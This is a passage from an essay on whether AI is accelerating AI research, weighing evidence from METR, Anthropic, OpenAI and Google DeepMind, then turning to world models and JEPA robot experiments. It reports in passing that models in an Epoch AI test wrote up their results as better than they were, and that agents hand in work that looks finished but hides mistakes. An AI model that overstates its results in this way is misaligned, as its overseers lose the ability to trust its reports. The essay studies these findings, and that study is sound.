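Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit in coding and mathematics, and may do so in much of AI research, but it would help less in fields such as biology, where feedback may have to come from slower real-world tests.

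Data also complicates the estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Some of that progress comes from filtering pretraining documents, which is probably a one-time gain. Some comes from better examples and practice tasks for post-training, and AI may be able to help produce more of those.

### The time it takes to retrain

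The model above also assumes that every improvement feeds back at once, but a leading company may need three months or more to train a new AI system before putting it to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. He shows that if generation time has a minimum above zero, capability can't reach infinity by any fixed date, no matter how much each generation adds.

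Ord retells a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on chips that they keep making faster. The chips take two years to double in speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed never becomes infinite, and the doublings stop getting quicker after three years and nine months. But speed still grows 16-fold a year from then on, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start.

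Forethought expects retraining to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a lab can cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a stronger model. Labs can also keep improving an existing model through post-training or better tools.

Ord is more doubtful about better tools. He expects their gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while generation times fall, settle at a much faster steady rate once they can't fall further, and finally level off.

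### Tasks that resist automation

By Amdahl's law, if people still have to do 10% of the work at their old speed, research can't become more than ten times faster. But that 10% may shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both getting more research out of each unit of compute and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out the limits from training and experiments.

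Suppose each doubling of the technology cuts the share of the work that people must do by 29%. That share falls from 10% to 7.1% and then to 5%, so the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 14 and then to 20. A single task that can't be automated could still cap the speed-up. If people must always do 2% of the work, the limit is 50 times.

Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks. The model covers research on hardware as well as software, so it only indirectly supports the idea of an explosion from software alone. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

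The agents of 2026 seem to run out of ideas early. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but only gets the low-hanging ones. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found easy improvements at first, but their gains roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labor kept producing gains for longer. The feedback will fade if better models only find the easy improvements faster, but it might not if each new model can also find harder ones.

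### The threshold before full automation

AI doesn't have to do all the research for the feedback to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company's staff and chips stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if their product is greater than 1. In the simple model of full automation, the last two multiply to 1, so the condition becomes r > 1.

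They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate the effect of better algorithms at 6.5. For the feedback to accelerate, one extra point on the index must then make research more productive by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

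Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. They assume that AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive while the index rose 16 points, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. They think fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress had not reached the threshold over that period but was getting closer.

That conclusion is fragile because it relies on an estimate for pretraining, in which algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The same paper cites another estimate, covering all the methods that go into a model, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. Using that figure raises the returns to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the average gain of 9% per point. The gain may also have risen recently. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent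 gain would be 19% per point. METR researchers who worked on the paper call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even after crossing the threshold, the feedback could still fade. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI rapidly improves the parts that are easy to check and then stalls on the rest. Ord adds that without strong assumptions about how growth works, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

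The acceleration could also be narrow, with algorithms improving very quickly at coding, mathematics and AI research benchmarks but much more slowly at work where success is hard to measure. In discussing models that treat progress as a growing number of AI researchers, Ho and Whitfill note that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. For the research-automation route to lead to AGI, the feedback has to produce abilities that the AI researchers didn't start with. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if a narrow system, while being optimized for better benchmark scores, discovered how to learn from far fewer examples and update its own weights during use.

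## How far AI has sped up AI research by late 2026

In October 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be right, because the first is an uplift in staff productivity and the second an acceleration in model progress. Estimates of the speed-up therefore depend heavily on what people measure. Researchers have timed programmers, counted code, tracked how fast a company's models improve and checked how many research tasks agents finish without help. The easiest measurements are the least direct evidence of whether AI makes AI improve faster.

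### Programmers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from large open-source projects listed work they already had to do and split it into tasks of an hour or two. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

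The developers mostly used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The gap between how fast they thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is still relevant, because much of the later evidence is self-reported.

METR (2026) then tried to repeat the trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect. But many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. METR thought it likely that AI sped developers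 up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

This problem gets worse as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to be in the group without AI, which leaves surveys as the remaining option. METR (2026) surveyed people about the value of their work rather than its speed. The distinction is sensible because an engineer might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the work has little value if nobody needs the dashboard.

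Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having staff who work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely, and its own rough guess was about 1.55 times. Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than four.

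METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, for its small sample, coarse answer options, and framing that may have influenced the answers. The 12-fold figure from October has an even weaker basis. It comes from informal Slack polls about Anthropic's most capable internal model and is double what staff reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People answered the polls with little effort, and METR gave them very little weight.

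OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the number of respondents at 101. If a team would be equally happy with 60 people and agents or 100 people and no agents, the agents multiply its labor by

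100 / 60 ≈ 1.67

That is still a guess about a hypothetical, but I find it more believable than a fourfold or 12-fold gain because researchers have some idea of what losing 40 colleagues would be like. It's also close to Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic.

### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. The amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026, to eight times its 2024 level. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

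Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that one can still learn a lot from it. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, Kwa calculated, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. A simple version of the reasoning (with invented weights) treats research output as

output = code^0.4 × other work^0.6

If code grows eightfold and the other work stays the same, output grows by 8^0.4, or about 2.3 times. This is more than the maximum speedup of 1.67 times that Amdahl's law gives for a project that is 40% coding, because engineers who merge eight times as much code must have taken on more work, or work that needs more code.

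The assumption about code quality is the weakest part of this estimate. If half the new lines are padding, useful code has increased only fourfold, and output grows by a factor of only about 1.7. Anthropic's staff disagree about quality, though many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now roughly as good.

Some of the extra code also does work that people would never have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably not have paid someone to spend that long on them, so they were worth less to the company than four years of labor.

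### The pace of progress at Anthropic

An investigation by METR, published on November 5, 2026, provides the best outside evidence of how much AI has sped up research across a whole company. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. They saw records of pretraining and reinforcement learning, computing power, spending on agents, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They also conducted about 15 interviews, according to the long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it thought too sensitive.

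METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025, and estimated that they gained points 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Thomas notes that the estimate varies more widely with the choice of method, and METR judges that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher number because it added newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and no other change in the pace.

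METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute kept growing, but its growth would have had to speed up to explain why progress did. METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the increase in Anthropic's pace, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one without AI's contribution, instead of 1.9 times.

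The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but probably also with a smaller effect. Researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to fit the evidence together. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research as an assistant and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would change soon.

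METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR cautioned, according to AP, that messier work may not have sped up as much. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a model was in practice. METR found no major obstacle to another year of progress, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the project.

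Outsiders can't check most of this. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that its conclusions depended on that evidence, but not what the evidence was. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

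So readers have to decide how far to trust METR. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It also seems to have had no wish to please Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR reviewed Anthropic's August public risk report and concluded that the report understated the acceleration. Several people who follow the subject closely, including some at METR, had expected a smaller effect.

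### Other explanations, and other companies

According to Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much of the acceleration came from AI. Naam, a technology writer who is critical of the usual forecasts, adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than extending a lead.

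This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. Spending on AI agents is also an input, so if Anthropic makes faster progress by running far more agents, an economist can correctly attribute the gain to spending and METR can correctly attribute it to AI. They would disagree only about how much progress Anthropic would have made by spending the same money on people and chips for experiments.

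An acceleration can also come from a new method. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after about April 2024 as in the two years before. Around then, AI companies turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A later Epoch AI analysis found a similar speed-up on three of four measures. At the time of the change, Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so AI labor can't have been the main cause. Since methods invented by people caused that speed-up, there is good reason to be careful about attributing the next one to AI labor based on timing alone.

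If AI were speeding up research everywhere, other companies' models should be improving faster too. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reports. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is less than 1.2 times the second, and the two cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

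Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment in the organization. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

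Even if Kavukcuoglu meant the term loosely, the two statements are hard to reconcile unless something was holding progress back. Research may get harder each year, with AI's help keeping the pace steady. AI could then be important to Google DeepMind without accelerating its progress. Or the company may have changed its mind in the roughly seven weeks between the statements.

### Time horizons and real work

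Company-wide figures combine everything that affects progress. To measure what the AI itself can do, METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

METR collects software tasks that range from seconds to many hours of work and records how long skilled people take on each. It runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve through the results. If t is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

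p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β (beta) describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. With h = 12 hours and β = 1, for example, it is 3 hours.

By this measure, progress has been very fast. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because the model had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic calculates that the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before.

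The latest estimates are rough. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few failures to show where its limit was. Lee adds that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while people at work often disagree about what needs doing or whether it was done well. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, praised the tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph* but objected to using human working time to measure difficulty. The two do sometimes differ, since multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes but has been trivial for machines for decades.

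OpenAI has published success rates for the work its researchers give to agents. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These rates are far lower than METR's horizons imply, since a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete well over half of all three-hour tasks.

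Naam compares AI's time horizons on METR's tasks with those for real work, both at an 80% success rate. The horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. It was about nine minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart for a single period. Mythos Preview had scored four hours on METR's tasks, and extrapolations to the newest models are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

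Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring task length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project, while OpenAI and Google estimate how long the work would take an employee who already knows the code. Naam accepts that such an expert may be up to ten times faster, and METR has long acknowledged the difference. A 16-minute job at OpenAI could therefore count as a task of more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. Even the full tenfold correction would still leave gaps of about 3 and 4 times, down from 33 and 41.

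One can also fit METR's curve to OpenAI's own numbers, using about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

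This is a crude calculation from two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones, so Naam's choice of an 80% success rate makes progress look slower than a 50% rate would.

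Success may depend on the kind of work at least as much as on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs, 29% of those that involved creating training and testing environments, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An agent that fails at most tasks of one kind will also fail at many of the short ones.

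Some of the improvement may also come from changes in what researchers delegate, OpenAI warns, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers could raise the success rate by giving agents more of the tasks they do well, or lower it by trying them on harder problems as they come to trust them.

Agents can be useful even if they often fail. If a researcher can spot a failure in five minutes, it makes sense to give an agent a three-hour task that it will fail half the time. OpenAI's researchers seem to agree. By October each was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Failures that are hard to spot are a bigger problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour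 research tasks* describes work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

### Original research

In most of the tasks above, someone else has chosen the goal. When the goal is also easy to score, AI can do better than people. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

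Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety: how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models, which is a serious limitation because a company needs methods that work in the models it releases.

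Two outside tests found much less ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one, developed by humans, that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent one.

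In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and the researchers may have been strict judges. Still, the pattern matches Epoch AI's test, where agents could also run experiments but could not produce a result that experts would accept.

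I put more weight on these tests than on Anthropic's success for predicting how agents would do on a new research problem. Anthropic's agents had a score to aim at and could try repeatedly, and most research problems don't come with a reliable score. The outside tests are already dated, though, because the field changes a lot in a few months and both used models that are no longer the best.

Some evidence suggests that models' research judgment is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which was shown how each session ended, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. Since Anthropic picked moments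 when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The change over five months is more informative, because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments.

OpenAI's researchers were also asked where the main ideas behind their latest models came from. Those working on pretraining credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, but some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every main idea for both models.

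### The loop today

AI companies now have a loop in the loose sense. Models write most of the code and run many of the experiments that produce the next models, which then do more of the work. People still choose the goals, supply nearly all the main ideas and catch the mistakes. Nobody has shown a leading company's AI designing and training its own successor without them. McCandlish, who has seen the evidence that Anthropic removed, says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training.

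It is less clear whether this loop has sped up AI progress. It probably has at Anthropic, and the effect may be large. OpenAI's public figures show little acceleration, and Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements. If AI assistance alone could double any company's pace, Google DeepMind should have noticed, unless it uses AI less effectively or started from a faster pace.

Even a reliable figure of 1.9 would not settle the main question about feedback, which is whether the speedup is a one-time gain from good assistants or the start of a continuing acceleration. The two would look the same over the first 12 months. The difference would show only later, when Anthropic's pace either stayed at about twice the old one or kept rising as the company used each new model in its research.

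The figure also covers only tasks whose answers a program or another model can check, so it is weak evidence about the abilities that supporters of the direct route think are missing.

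## World models and embodiment: the case for learning from the physical world

Supporters of the direct route most often say that AI lacks an understanding of the physical world. They make two independent claims. The first is that general intelligence needs a world model, which would let a system predict that a cup pushed off a table will fall. The second is that it needs embodiment, meaning a real or closely simulated body through which the system senses and acts. A system without a body could learn from video that cups fall. Rodney Brooks's robots in the 1980s avoided furniture without an internal model of the room.

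LeCun, the best-known advocate of world models, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and now chairs the Paris startup AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 but had no product as of June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun argues that large language models can't predict the consequences of their actions and so can't really plan. In September 2026 he said at Sciences Po in Paris that these models were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports.

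### How LeCun's architecture learns and plans

LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a patch of video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that learns in two stages. The first stage uses more than a million hours of internet video and no robots:

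1. A program cuts a short clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A neural network, the encoder, turns the visible blocks into embeddings.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes those embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and guesses the embeddings of the hidden blocks.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, which gives the correct embeddings.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to shrink the difference between the guess and the answer.

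In symbols, training minimizes

‖P(E(visible blocks), positions) − E′(whole clip)‖

where P is the predictor, E the encoder and E′ its copy. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over the hidden blocks. The copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's, and training never adjusts them directly. Without that precaution, the encoder could give every clip the same embedding. The predictor would then always be right, and neither network would have learned anything.

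LeCun's approach predicts embeddings instead of pixels because most of the detail in a video is unpredictable. Suppose someone throws a ball past a tree on a windy day. A model that predicts pixels spends much of its capacity on the leaves, whose movement nobody could predict. An encoder can drop the leaves and keep the path of the ball. LeCun expects any model that tries to predict every detail of the future to fail. The drawback of his approach is that if the encoder drops something a task depends on, the predictor can't recover it and planning can't use it.

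After the first stage, the system can fill in missing parts of a video, but it does not represent its own actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. This predictor takes the current embedding z, the gripper's position and state s, and a proposed movement a, and predicts the resulting embedding.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The system encodes the picture as z_goal and looks for the movement

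a* = argmin ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖

that is, the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It draws 800 candidate movements at random, predicts where each would lead, keeps the best ones and draws new candidates close to them. After ten rounds the arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again.

### The JEPA robot experiments

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data and compared it with Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations. Each result below covers 20 trials, ten per laboratory.

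| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded more often at placing objects than at grasping them, which seems odd because it can't place a cup it hasn't picked up. The placing tasks included two extra pictures of intermediate steps, which probably helped. With 20 trials, chance could also have strongly affected the results.

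In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that predicts video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds with 800. The arm never picked up and placed an object with Cosmos. The timings are fair evidence that planning with embeddings takes less computation, but Assran and colleagues knew of nobody who had controlled a robot with Cosmos before, so specialists might get better results from it.

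The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Prediction errors build up over a long sequence of movements, so the robot needed those intermediate pictures.

In October 2026, Meta's researchers published a much larger version, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), with models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The data included 6,692 hours of recorded actions, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2 had. On a real arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and completed a pick-and-place task in 27%. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but this time the robot got only a picture of the final result and had to work out the intermediate steps itself.

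The more important result is that prediction error fell smoothly as training compute C grew, following

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where L is the error, E is an error that no amount of compute removes, and A, α and γ are constants. Zholus and colleagues fitted this curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models well. Abilities also appeared in a sensible order. In simulation, models learned to reach a position at about 10²⁰ calculations of training, to get around an obstacle at about 10²¹ and to push an object toward a target at about 10²².

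This is encouraging for LeCun's approach, because language models improved in much the same predictable way. But the curve also shows the 8-billion-parameter model close to the floor E, where more compute hardly helps without better data or training. Training the models to predict further ahead did lower the floor. Another weakness is that the predictor gives one answer even when several outcomes are plausible, as when a bottle might tip left or right. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes a JEPA variant that represents such uncertainty, but researchers had tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

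### Other kinds of world model

Most other world-model programs generate something people can look at. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a photorealistic scene that an AI agent can move around in. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that these scenes last only a few minutes and allow little beyond walking and jumping. Genie 3 is meant to give agents somewhere to practice, whereas V-JEPA 2 predicts the results of a robot's movements so that the robot can choose between them.

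World Labs, computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, emphasizes three-dimensional structure more. It wrote that Genie 3 and its own video generator show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city can look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. LeCun has a similar criticism of generating pixels, but he wants to leave out whatever can't be predicted, while World Labs wants to model the scene's geometry.

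PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, combines the two approaches. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), it predicts changes in an internal representation, as JEPA does, and then reconstructs the video so that people can compare the prediction with what really happens. The startup Odyssey connects its video model to separate controllers. Inc. Russia reports the company's claim that a few dozen hours of demonstrations were enough to control several robot arms, and that the arms then corrected kinds of failed grasps that were not in the demonstrations.

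### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun often supports his case with a comparison of data. Training a large language model takes about 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at about 3 bytes each:

20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

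The child has received almost twice as much data as the model, nearly all of it about the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun made this argument again at a Paris conference in July 2026.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on how much text is assumed. Xataka reports that LeCun has also used a figure of 30 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes per token, that is 90 terabytes, so the child has seen 1.3 times as much data as the text contains, rather than 1.9 times. Xataka also cites an Epoch AI estimate of roughly 300 trillion tokens of good public text, or 900 terabytes, which is almost eight times what the child has seen.

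Visual data is also highly redundant. A child looking around a bedroom sees nearly the same picture from one second to the next, while each new sentence in a book usually adds something. Text is redundant too, but with LeCun's original numbers, the child takes in more non-redundant data than a language model only if vision is less than about 1.9 times as redundant as text, and it is almost certainly much more redundant than that. LeCun's supporters can answer that redundancy helps learning, because a system can only learn to predict one part of a scene from another if the parts are related. That is a good reason to train on video, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a count of bytes measures how much there is to learn.

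People blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument. They receive almost none of the 115 terabytes and still reach full human intelligence, so that much visual data can't be a requirement. But they do have touch, hearing, a body that moves and other people to talk to, so their case counts against the data comparison much more than against the claim that intelligence needs a body.

V-JEPA 2 gives another reason for doubt. It trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, but the resulting robot grasped a box in only a quarter of its trials, which any four-year-old can beat. The video was low-resolution, and the child can also touch things, but the child must also have a much better way of learning from what it sees. If so, LeCun's argument that current models learn from the world in the wrong way is stronger than his argument about the amount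 of data.

### World models inside language models

A language model might also form a world model without anyone designing one. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model's internal activity came to represent the board. In a later experiment, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly even though their internal maps were full of nonsensical routes, so accurate predictions don't necessarily indicate a good world model.

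Developers now train the leading language models on images and often on video, so LeCun's complaint that language models are limited to text is also out of date for these models. Controlling a robot is a good test of what they have learned from this data, because they have to anticipate what each movement will do.

In July 2026, general models were still bad at controlling robots. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the best general model in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded at 5.5% of tasks on LIBERO, a standard robot-arm test, while a specialized robot model scored 86%. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra used camera images to choose where each gripper should go,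 and ordinary software worked out how to move the joints. Without any fine-tuning for robots, Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, compared with 0.88% for the older GPT-5.5. The best of 40 specialized models on the public leaderboard had averaged 19.34%, though those models had not received the written task descriptions that Astra got.

Astra and the specialized models were good at very different things:

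| RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange number tiles into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
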